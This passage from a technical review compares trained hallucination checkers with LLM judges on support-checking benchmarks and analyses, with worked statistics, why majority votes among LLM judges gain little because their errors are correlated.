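The 2024 comparison between MiniCheck and GPT-4 gave GPT-4 instructions but no worked examples. Seo and colleagues gave each language model nine examples with explanations, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". On ClearFacts, the examples raised macro F1 from 85.4 to 88.7 percent for o1, from 83.3 to 87.3 for GPT-4o and from 67.2 to 73.9 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Eleven of the 12 models improved. The choice of examples made little difference for GPT-4o, which scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets.

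Some of the gain may come from stricter instructions rather than the examples. The prompt without examples let the model accept a claim if the document "strongly implied" it, while the prompt with examples required the model to reject a claim if any of its information was missing from the document. Either way, a developer can get the gain without training a model, so comparing a trained checker with a judge given a bare prompt understates what the judge can do.

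Large judges had the greatest advantage on claims that need several steps of inference. Here are the macro F1 scores on parts of ClearFacts for MiniCheck 7B and for o1 with worked examples.

| Items | MiniCheck 7B | o1 with examples |
|---|---|---|
| REVEAL (steps of model-written reasoning) | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| WiCE (Wikipedia sentences and their cited sources) | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 78.6 | 90.4 |
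| HoVer (facts from several documents) | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| CoverBench (tables, calculations) | 60.0 | 78.5 |

The first three rows use fewer than 100 items each, so a few items could change their scores by several points. HoVer and CoverBench have more than 230 each. MiniCheck's score on HoVer is much better than the near-chance results that Yin and colleagues found for trained checkers and GPT-4.1. Seo and colleagues removed claims that were unclear on their own, which may explain part of the difference.

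They then tested whether training could close the gap. A language model extracted a fact from a Wikipedia page, asked a question about it and answered the question from another page. For example, the fact "Computers can execute programs" led to the question of what a program is. Repeating this produced a chain of facts, each with its own source, and the model then wrote a claim that needed all of them. To make unsupported claims, the team removed some of the sources or altered a detail. Adding 25,200 of these examples to an existing entailment collection raised an 8-billion-parameter checker's macro F1 by 7.5 points on CoverBench and 5.4 on HoVer, with little change elsewhere. The trained checker still trailed o1 on both. Having it write out its reasoning did not change its scores, so the improvement came from the training examples.

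### FaithJudge and the Vectara leaderboard

Tamber and colleagues also ran trained checkers on the four collections of summaries they had used to test judges. When MiniCheck 7B received one claim at a time, its average balanced accuracy was 71.2 percent, about two points below GPT-4o's. With whole summaries it reached 73.5 percent, three to four points below GPT-4o's. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size as MiniCheck but had no training for the task, was about 15 points behind it on whole summaries. A developer limited to a small model therefore has a strong reason to use one trained for the task.

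None of these checkers did well on FaithBench. To improve on them, the team developed FaithJudge, described earlier, which shows a judge labelled summaries of the same article. With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge missed 19 percent of the hallucinated summaries in FaithBench and flagged 13 percent of the consistent ones. On RAGTruth, it raised the same judge's balanced accuracy from 75.1 to 85.1 percent on business descriptions and from 81.6 to 85.4 percent on answers to questions.

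The company Vectara runs a public leaderboard that ranks language models by how often they hallucinate in summaries. It detects hallucinations with HHEM, a trained model whose open version has 110 million parameters. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, ranked ten language models by the hallucinations that people had found in FaithBench, then compared this ranking with those from the leaderboard and FaithJudge. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, the leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order from the human ranking, and FaithJudge put 6 in the opposite order.

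The comparison is somewhat unfair to HHEM, because its disagreements with other checkers helped determine which articles went into FaithBench. The leaderboard also covers many other articles, and the models may rank differently on those. But HHEM orders a third of the pairs differently from people, so it is a weak basis for choosing between two models with similar rates.

Vectara has since introduced a harder benchmark with a non-public set of articles. Hobbs and Hinson report that on October 22, 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had measured rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent on the leaderboard. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6 percent. Newer models may really add more unsupported material to their summaries. They may also paraphrase more freely, which could make a small checker raise more false alarms. Distinguishing between these explanations would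 require human labels for the newer models' summaries.

### Long sources and short inputs

Faujdar and Kadvani's experiment shows that the setup can easily make an entailment check look worse than it is, though they did not run an LLM judge. They ran a 184-million-parameter entailment model on a laptop, using HaluEval, a collection for which ChatGPT wrote deliberately wrong answers, dialogue replies and summaries. They set the thresholds on 1,000 items per task and tested on 2,000 others.

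The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a checker gives a hallucinated item a worse score than a supported one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The entailment check reached 79.5 percent on question answering, 71.3 on dialogue and 56.7 on summaries. On question answering, it flagged about 9 percent of the correct answers. On summaries, it missed 29 percent of the hallucinations and flagged about 60 percent of the correct summaries, which would make it useless in practice.

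Much of the failure on summaries came from the 800-character limit. Doubling the limit raised the AUROC to 62.9 percent. Doubling it again lowered the AUROC to 57.7 percent, because the text was then longer than the model was configured to handle. Splitting the source into chunks and averaging the best-span scores gave 68.3 percent but took about 20 times as many comparisons. Summaries were still the hardest task.

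The best result on question answering, 87.3 percent, came from combining the entailment score with a measure of similarity to the source, with greater similarity counted as a sign of hallucination. This works on HaluEval because ChatGPT wrote wrong answers that sounded plausible and often stayed closer to the source than the correct answers did. A developer can't expect a product's real errors to follow the same pattern. Any comparison with a judge on these items would have to leave out the similarity measure, because its benefit comes from how HaluEval's wrong answers were written.

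### Code and tool output

Programming assistants answer from source code and the output of software tools, which look very different from the news articles and web pages in most benchmarks. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, built a test that covers both. Their code items start from real requests to fix a program and the correct fixes. A language model then wrote small changes to some of the fixes, such as replacing a function's name with one that doesn't exist. A program applied each change, so the team knew exactly which characters were wrong. They reviewed all the code test items with the help of a model and kept 2,015.

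The checkers had to mark the unsupported text. Span-F1 measures how well the characters they marked overlap with the unsupported ones. The table compares gpt-oss-120b, a judge with no specific training on such items, with two models trained on them.

| Source | Trained, 2 billion parameters | Trained, 307 million parameters | gpt-oss-120b, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
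| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Research papers | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Software guides | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Wikipedia | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The best untrained judge on code was Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, which scored 0.22 with a prompt written for the task. It marked 59 percent of the wrong text, but only 13 percent of what it marked was wrong. Judges often called correct new code a fabrication because it did not appear in the existing program. A fix has to contain something new, so the evidence supports it if the request calls for the change and the functions it uses exist. Judges usually compare an answer with a document, which does not fit this task, and the tailored prompt corrected this only slightly.

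Ready-made trained checkers failed in the same way. MiniCheck 7B flagged practically every answer. Half of the answers contained an error, so this gave it an F1 of 0.67 on whole answers without separating good answers from bad. The best judge reached only 0.70, while the 2-billion-parameter model reached 0.84.

This large model was trained for the task, but it writes out the unsupported passages as a judge does. The distinction between the two kinds of checker is becoming less clear. Other recent results also favour language models trained for the task. On RAGTruth, *SIRIN* (2026) reports an AUROC of 91.8 to 93.5 percent, depending on the task, for a trained 4-billion-parameter judge. GPT-5.4-mini, without such training, scored 82.0 to 88.8 percent. Smaller trained encoders, the type of model behind many entailment checks, scored 80 to 82 percent on question answering and only 62 to 63 percent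 on summaries. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter checker that performed about as well as GPT-4o on RAGTruth.

### Which checker suits which claims

When a claim stays close to the source's wording, a small trained checker is usually enough. REVEAL had the most near-copies of the source among the collections Seo and colleagues sampled, and MiniCheck matched o1 on it even after they had removed those near-copies. When the wording is close, the supporting text is easy to find and the comparison needs no further inference, so a large judge costs more and adds little. The exception is a claim that nearly copies the source but changes one name or number.

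A judge that can read the whole source has an advantage when the source is long, especially if the answer is long too. The two decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested had a balanced accuracy of about 80 percent for documents under 200 words and 74 to 75 percent for those of 800 words or more. The mix of collections also changes with length, so length may not be the only cause of the drop. On AggreFact-CNN, where a summary of several sentences may contain one wrong detail, the decision models missed 63 and 67 percent of the unsupported items. GauntletScore got 15 items right that decision model A got wrong, and eight of those depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time. Splitting up a long answer may therefore help as much as changing the checker.

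Large judges also do better on claims that combine several facts. They can write out intermediate results, and their general training includes calculations and tables, which small checkers have rarely seen. Training can narrow this gap. *FaithLens* (2025) describes a trained checker that scored 82.9 on HoVer, compared with 73.6 for GPT-4o with a bare prompt and 85.4 for GPT-4o with worked examples. The checker costs about a thousandth as much to run as o1.

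Entailment checkers and LLM judges both have trouble with unfamiliar formats unless they have been adapted to them. A general judge can handle a software guide because the guide reads much like any other document. For code, a larger judge or a better prompt did not make up for a lack of training on similar items.

### Does training help only on familiar data?

Trained checkers may outperform LLM judges only when the test resembles their training data. The code experiment supports this. An earlier detector from the same group, trained only on ordinary text, had a span-F1 of 0.17 on code, slightly below the untrained judges. The new detectors were tested on programs absent from their training data, but the same procedure produced the errors in both the training and test programs. Their advantage might be smaller on mistakes that a programming assistant makes on its own.

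Similarly, a checker trained on RAGTruth's labelled answers learns the mistakes of six language models and the annotators' habits. Neither would help much in checking a new model whose errors are subtler.

Some results suggest that a checker can do well without training data similar to the test set. MiniCheck did well on LLM-AggreFact without training on any of the benchmark's datasets. Training on the synthetic Wikipedia claims that Seo and colleagues used also improved results on CoverBench, which includes tables and calculations. Similar training data also don't guarantee good results. HHEM was trained partly on RAGTruth, but its balanced accuracy on RAGTruth summaries was only 64 to 68 percent, while GPT-4o reached 76 to 85 percent without task-specific training.

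So training transfers if it teaches a skill that the new claims also need, such as combining sentences, but transfers poorly when the new task changes what counts as support, as with code. An untrained judge has a similar problem, because its prompt also reflects someone's experience with particular errors. The fairest test would give the judge worked examples from the trained checker's training data. On the 12 collections in *FaithLens*, giving GPT-4o examples reduced the trained checker's lead from about 10 points to 4.

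### Does the score measure skill or a convention?

A benchmark's labels may favour one kind of checker. Claim (d) of the trial example, that the drug prevents strokes, is "not settled" under a strict rule and arguably supported under a looser one. If the benchmark follows the strict rule, a checker that follows the looser one loses points even if it makes no errors in interpreting the text.

Results on GrayFacts suggest that this happens often with ambiguous claims. With the bare prompt, o1 labelled more than 80 percent of them supported, and its very low score implies that the original annotators had labelled most of them unsupported. MiniCheck labelled 56 percent supported, which is closer to the annotators' labels but doesn't show that it was better at checking claims against the documents. Even the two best language models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the same label to only 69 percent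 of these claims, compared with 85 percent on ClearFacts.

Adding worked examples and stricter instructions to the prompt changed how the judges treated doubtful claims, as well as their accuracy. Given the same documents and the same ambiguous claims that depended on outside knowledge, o3-mini called 81 percent of the claims supported with the bare prompt and 44 percent with the longer one. A judge can therefore agree more often with a benchmark's labels by learning how its annotators treat doubtful cases, and a trained checker can learn the same from its training labels.

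Convention can't explain every difference, because o1 still leads MiniCheck by a wide margin on HoVer and CoverBench in ClearFacts, which leaves out the claims that reviewers found ambiguous. Unclear wording doesn't always make a benchmark hard, either. In a sample of 100 RAGTruth claims, 85 were unclear when read alone, compared with 63 in ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions. But the leading systems score 87 to 91 percent on RAGTruth and 59 to 61 percent on ExpertQA, so something else must make ExpertQA difficult.

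A developer can test how much a ranking of checkers depends on the way ambiguous claims are counted by scoring those claims separately, or by counting them first as supported and then as unsupported. If the same checker leads both times, the choice doesn't depend on how they are counted. If the order changes, the developer has to decide how the product should treat such claims before choosing a checker. A medical product might reject a statement that readers could only infer from the source, while a news summariser might accept it.

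## Majority voting and the independence it needs

A developer who doesn't know which judge to trust can ask several and take the majority verdict on each claim. This works well if the judges make different mistakes, because those that are right about a claim then usually outnumber those that are wrong. But tests suggest that language models' mistakes overlap heavily. In one experiment, nine judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones, and the majority was never clearly better than the best single judge.

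### Condorcet's argument

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, made the case for majority decisions in 1785. Applied to judges, his argument has four premises:

1. Each judge is right more often than not.
2. Errors are independent, so learning that one judge is wrong about a claim doesn't change the chance that another is wrong.
3. All votes count equally.
4. All judges answer the same question.

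Suppose that k judges all have the same accuracy p, and that k is odd, so a yes-or-no vote can't tie. The majority is right whenever more than half of the judges are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than k/2

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to pick j judges out of k. With three judges, each with an accuracy of 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. This probability rises to 0.837 with five such judges and 0.901 with nine, and it approaches 1 as more are added.

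The improvement comes from close votes. Two extra judges can change a three-judge verdict only if the vote was 2 to 1 and both new judges side with the minority. They overturn a correct verdict with probability 0.441 × 0.3² = 0.040 and a wrong one with probability 0.189 × 0.7² = 0.093, so accuracy rises by 0.053. If each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, adding judges lowers accuracy, and a majority of nine is right 27 percent of the time.

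### Where the premises fail

For a support check, the first premise has to hold separately for supported and unsupported claims, and a lenient judge may not meet it for unsupported ones. The table gives percentages for independent judges that each miss 60 percent of unsupported claims and flag 5 percent of supported ones, when 10 percent of all claims are unsupported.

| Judges | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
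|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 5.0 | 89.5 | 67.5 |
| 3 | 64.8 | 0.7 | 92.9 | 67.2 |
| 9 | 73.3 | under 0.1 | 92.7 | 63.3 |

Voting almost eliminates false alarms, which improves accuracy, but it makes misses more common. So a panel of lenient judges can be worse at finding hallucinations than one of its members, even if their errors are independent. This is why, in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, a minority veto caught more of the invalid feedback than a majority vote did.

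Average accuracy can also hide claims that most judges get wrong. Suppose each judge is right with probability 0.8 on four fifths of the claims and 0.3 on the rest, for an average of 0.7. A majority vote of nine judges is then right 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 90.1 percent if each judge had a 0.7 probability of being right on every claim. Adding more judges would not help, because a very large panel gets every easy claim right and every hard one wrong, for an accuracy of 80 percent. Claim (f) of the trial example, that strokes can cause paralysis, could be such a hard claim if the judges rely on their own knowledge.

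Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *RAL2M*, had five small open models judge whether a stored answer fitted a customer's question. The majority was right on 60.2 percent of items, while the best single judge was right on 63.6 percent. At least one of the five was right on 98.5 percent of items, and they conclude that a better method could correct many of the majority's errors. The 98.5 percent figure is less encouraging than it looks, because if all five judges guessed by flipping a coin, at least one would be right 96.9 percent of the time.

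In the same experiment, Hong and colleagues added judges in random order. Going from two judges to three cut the majority's accuracy from 58.6 to 48.4 percent and raised the share of unsuitable answers it accepted from 42.0 to 87.2 percent. A judge that accepts nearly everything could have this effect. If three independent judges each miss 30 percent of unsupported claims, their majority misses 21.6 percent. If one of them is replaced by a judge that accepts everything, the majority misses a claim whenever either of the other two does, which happens 51 percent of the time. Independence also does not make up for poor accuracy. The verdicts of Mistral 7B, one of the five judges, were almost uncorrelated with the others, but it was right only 43 percent of the time.

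Equal votes are a disadvantage when one judge is much better than the rest. Three independent judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 have a majority accuracy of 0.792, so the developer would do better to use the first judge alone.

The fourth premise fails when judges apply different standards. If two judges assess whether a claim is true and a third assesses whether the source supports it, the majority verdict on claim (f) will be "supported". Different prompts can cause a milder version of the problem, such as when one requires indisputable evidence for every sentence and another allows reasonable inferences.

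### The effective number of votes

To measure how far errors overlap, score each judge 1 on every item it gets wrong and 0 on every item it gets right, then compute the correlation between two judges' scores. If both have the same error rate e, the correlation is

r = (share of items that both get wrong − e²) / (e × (1 − e))

If two judges are each wrong on 30 percent of items and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9 percent. If both are wrong on 17.2 percent, the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.39.

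The effective number of votes converts this correlation into a number of independent judges. If a single judge's score has variance v, the average of k independent scores has variance v/k. If the scores have a mean correlation of r, the variance of their average is v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. Setting this equal to v/n and solving for n gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it for respondents who resemble one another. For nine judges with r = 0.391, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. If the mean correlation stays the same as k grows, the result approaches but never exceeds 1/r, here 2.56.

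This formula describes the variance of an average and does not predict how often a majority is right. Suppose nine judges each have an accuracy of 0.7, with r = 0.391. If they all return one judge's verdict on 39.1 percent of the claims and vote independently on the rest, the majority is right 82.3 percent of the time. The majority may do much worse if the same accuracy and correlation arise because claims differ in difficulty.

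The beta-binomial model covers this second case. It gives every item its own probability q that a judge gets it right, and lets the judges vote independently once q is fixed. Across items, q follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with the parameters

α = p × s and β = (1 − p) × s, where s = 1/r − 1

The average of q is p, and the correlation between two judges' errors is r. When r is close to 0, q is nearly the same for every item and the model reduces to Condorcet's formula. When r is close to 1, q is close to 0 or 1 for nearly every item, so the judges are almost always all correct or all wrong. The majority's predicted accuracy is the average of Condorcet's formula over the distribution of q. The table shows this average for judges with an accuracy of 70 percent.

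| Judges | Majority accuracy, independent errors | Majority accuracy, beta-binomial with r = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 78.4 | 72.2 |
| 5 | 83.7 | 73.1 |
| 9 | 90.1 | 73.7 |

### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli (2026) measured the correlation of 0.391 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The items came from ChaosNLI, where 100 people labelled each item, and the label that most of them chose counted as correct. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each of ChaosNLI's three parts, with equal numbers from the least, moderately and most disputed thirds.

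In two parts, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to deciding whether a claim is supported, contradicted or not settled. In the third, AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli also ran the judges on RewardBench, where they chose the better of two answers. The "if independent" column comes from a simulation that kept each judge's pattern of errors at each of three levels of human disagreement but removed any other link between judges.

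| Items | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Best judge (%) | Majority of nine (%) | Majority if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 84.2 | 77.7 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 91.2 | 88.7 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 95.5 | 92.7 | 99.5 |

Choosing the best judge by its score on the same items slightly favours that judge. With 1,000 items per part, this bias is very unlikely to explain its 6.5-point lead over the majority on SNLI, but the difference on MNLI could easily be due to chance.

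On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. The beta-binomial model fits this pattern well. With the judges' average accuracy of 67.5 percent and a correlation of 0.391, it predicts that all nine would be right on 288 items and wrong on 47, and that a majority would be right on 71 percent of items.

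Unanimous verdicts were therefore much less reliable than they seemed. The judges all chose the same label for 319 items, and that label was wrong on 9.1 percent of them. If the judges had been independent, it would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent. Disagreement was still informative, since the majority was wrong on 37 percent of the items with split votes. But a developer who sends only those items to a human reviewer would miss the unanimous errors.

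Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding some randomness to the judges' output barely changed the effective number of votes, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.17. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 1.94 and lowered the majority's accuracy from 72.0 to 69.2 percent. Kohli concludes that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors.

Choosing judges from different developers helped little. Pairs from the same family had a correlation only 0.047 higher than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Removing a judge raised the majority's accuracy in six of nine cases, and the largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro.

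Kohli also tried three more complex ways of combining the votes. Weighting each judge by its accuracy on labelled items raised the MNLI result only from 72.0 to 72.2 percent and did not change the results on the other datasets. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, without correct labels. It reached 70.7 percent on MNLI, worse than a plain majority, but 89.5 percent on AlphaNLI, where it closed about a tenth of the gap between the plain majority and the prediction for independent judges. The third method used the correlations between judges to choose weights. It had the best result on RewardBench, 94.1 percent, but reached only 86.2 percent on AlphaNLI, below the plain majority.

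Kohli infers from these results that no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote out of about 2.2 effective ones. As a claim about accuracy, this is too strong, because giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and on SNLI it would close 46 percent of the gap. The experiment shows only that the methods tested failed to find such weights, though finding the best judge does require some correct labels.

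### Larger panels, repeated calls and stronger models

Far larger panels have the same problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave ChaosNLI items to 32 models. Calculated from their errors in the same way, the 32 models provided between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, no more than Kohli's nine judges.

The choice of members mattered slightly more than their number. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. In every case, they found a swap that made the panel's errors more diverse and its majority more accurate, even though the judges they removed ranked among the top six in accuracy and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 points, and finding the swaps required knowing the correct labels.

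Asking one model several times adds even less independent information. Yang and colleagues repeatedly asked each model to choose the better of two answers, with enough randomness for its verdicts to vary. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, errors from repeated calls to the same Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.944 to 0.972, so five calls gave at most 1.05 effective votes. For MiniMax models, the correlations were 0.664 to 0.706, and five calls gave 1.3 to 1.4 effective votes.

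The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3 percent of the comparisons with one call, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five. The gain from one call to five amounts to eight comparisons. Because the model's accuracy with one call was below one half, Condorcet's formula would have predicted a fall to about 43 percent with five.

Across all panels of repeated calls, the formula for independent votes was typically off by 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 on a second collection, PandaLM. The beta-binomial model was typically off by 0.8 and 0.4 points, and always by less than 2. Yang and colleagues estimated the correlations from the same votes, so the small errors show that the model fits these votes well but don't test whether it can forecast results on new items. Panels of different models also did worse than the independence formula predicts.

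Earlier work on multiple-choice questions had found, on a large scale, that models trained by different companies can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 percent on the second. Random wrong answers would have matched 33 and 13 percent of the time.

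Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors, more accurate models shared more errors. In a yes-or-no support check, two judges that are both wrong about a claim always give the same verdict, so these percentages don't translate directly into error correlations. But they show that the overlap extends well beyond a few closely related models.

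Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two very accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. The basic form is

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two models that are each 90 percent accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of yes-or-no questions if their errors were independent. If they match on 91 percent instead, their similarity is the extra agreement divided by the most extra agreement possible, or 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. For judges with equal error rates, this equals r. The full version of the measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer.

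Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with their accuracy. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend, but they could not establish a cause. None of Kohli's judges is a current model. If the trend has continued, replacing them with today's strongest models would make the judges better but not more independent, though nobody has shown this for support verdicts.

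### Shared errors or contested labels

When nine judges all disagree with a label, the problem may be the label. Suppose 55 of 100 people say that a text entails a claim and 45 say that it leaves the claim open, so the label is "entailed". If all nine judges answer that the text leaves the claim open, they are counted as making nine identical errors, although nearly half of the people agree with them.

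Some of the shared errors in Kohli's experiment are of this kind. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on 22, no label had the support of half the people. On average, 35 percent of the people had chosen the panel's answer.

The 179 MNLI items on which at least 80 percent of people chose the same label give a more direct test, because that agreement removes most of the doubt about the correct answer. If contested labels caused the overlap, the judges' errors should be nearly independent on these items. The effective number of votes was 2.67, which implies a correlation of about 0.30, compared with 0.39 on all items. Contested labels therefore seem to explain part of the overlap, but a large part remains. The estimate is rough because the sample is small and up to one in five people could still disagree with the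 majority label on any item.

For comparison, Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from those people had given each item. The draws are independent, so their errors can correlate only because some items are more disputed than others. The panels had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, which implies correlations of about 0.08 on MNLI, 0.12 on SNLI and 0.16 on AlphaNLI. The judges' correlations were two to five times as high.

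Li and colleagues compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it, rather than relying on a single correct label. A panel that split 60 to 40 where people did would get full credit. The vote shares of the 32 judges were about as close to the human shares as those of 2.3, 3.8 or 3.4 randomly chosen people, depending on the part of ChaosNLI. By extrapolation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would match the human shares no more closely than four people would. Ambiguity alone can't explain this limit, because judges that simply reflected human disagreement would keep getting closer to the human shares as their number grew.

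A support check that only separates supported from unsupported claims treats "contradicted" and "not settled" alike. On 21 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, the panel had confused those two labels, so a verdict of "unsupported" would have been right. On another 23, the panel rejected an entailed claim, which would be a false alarm. Most of these shared errors would therefore not have let an unsupported claim through, although lenient judges could produce a different mix of errors on other claims.

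Support benchmarks also have far fewer than 100 labels per claim, and Seo and colleagues found many wrong labels. A wrong label makes all the accurate judges appear to err together. Correlations measured on such a benchmark therefore probably overstate how many real mistakes judges share. So a developer should check a sample of unanimous "errors" by hand before concluding that a panel is useless.

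### The case for a panel anyway

The experiment that popularised panels had a better result. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at Cohere combined three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The judges decided whether an answer contained the correct answer given in a reference. The table shows the judges' agreement with human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

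| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Majority of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

Kohli reconciles the two experiments by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, but the panel also beat its best member on two of the three collections, though only by 0.014 and 0.004. Equal votes do least harm when the members are about equally good, as these three were. The panel's large advantage over GPT-4 is weaker evidence, because telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its agreement on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel's clearest advantage was its price, which was a seventh to an eighth of GPT-4 Turbo's at the time.

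Another argument for panels is that nobody knows the best judge in advance. In the table, the best judge is Haiku on two collections and Command R on the third. In Kohli's experiment, Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, and Yang and colleagues also found that no judge was best on all their collections. A developer who picks one judge without testing it may get a poor one, while a majority vote usually scores close to the better members. This is a good reason to use a panel when there are no labelled claims, but a weaker one when there are some. With 300 labelled items, a gap as large as the one on SNLI, 84.2 against 77.7 percent, would be about twice its standard error, and a gap too small to detect would matter little.

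A third argument is that averaging dilutes favouritism. If one of three judges scores its own model 6 points too high and the others are neutral, the average is only 2 points too high. Verga and colleagues found that the gap between the panel's scores and human scores varied less from model to model than it did for any single judge. The standard deviation was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5. On one collection, each judge was most generous to its own model, relative to human scores.

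Averaging removes favouritism only if the other judges don't share it. When Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without a reference, every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the analysis accounted for accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from the more accurate Llama 3.1 70B. Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they used one model's answers as the answer key. Models less accurate than that one scored too high, because the mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. A panel of similar judges would keep much of this bias, since its members would favour the same models.

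An average can also fail if one judge malfunctions. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky prove in *RoPoLL* that with the usual way of pooling scores, a single corrupted judge can bias the result without limit. Such a judge might refuse to answer or give everything the same score. For yes-or-no verdicts the damage is limited, because one judge in three can shift an average by at most a third and can change a majority only when the other two disagree. But the other two may disagree often, as the example of the judge that passes everything shows.

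### A three-judge majority in practice

Major benchmarks now use panels of judges. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft test of how well AI products understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, uses the majority vote of GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. For the expert-level questions, specialists wrote 5,414 short statements that good answers should contain, and each judge decides whether an answer makes a given statement. The judges don't see the source files, so they don't check whether the files support the answer.

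Shaik and colleagues defend the panel by arguing that its scores are stable and that no judge is redundant. Regrading the same answers changed a product's score by a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. Any two judges agreed on only 78 to 89 percent of the verdicts, and the third judge decided the rest.

Stability is weak evidence of accuracy, because a bias that all three judges share would return unchanged every time.

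The second argument fails when checked against the published figures. When three yes-or-no verdicts are not unanimous, exactly one judge is outvoted, so the rates at which each pair of judges disagreed (11.1, 14.0 and 22.0 percent) determine how often each judge was outvoted.

| Judge | Statements it passed (%) | Verdicts on which the other two outvoted it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.5 | about 10 |
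| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 53.6 | about 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.7 | about 12 |

GPT-5.4 Thinking gave the same verdict as the majority more than 98 percent of the time, so using it alone would have produced almost the same scores at a fraction of the cost. Claude and Gemini mostly cancelled each other out because one was more lenient and the other stricter. The panel still had some value, because nobody could have known beforehand which judge would be in the middle. But the scores depend on that judge's standard, and three different judges could have shifted them by several points.

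The same figures show that the other two judges rarely overruled GPT-5.4, so the vote could have done little to dilute any favouritism towards its successor, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Thinking. The benchmark ranks GPT-5.5 Thinking first, 2.5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, but nothing published shows that GPT-5.4 favours it.

Shaik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the judges with people and can't rule out a shared bias. If people labeled some of the roughly 24 percent of verdicts on which the judges split, their labels would show which judge's standard is closest to their own. People would also have to label a sample of the unanimous verdicts to find the errors that all three judges share.

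## Alternatives to a majority vote

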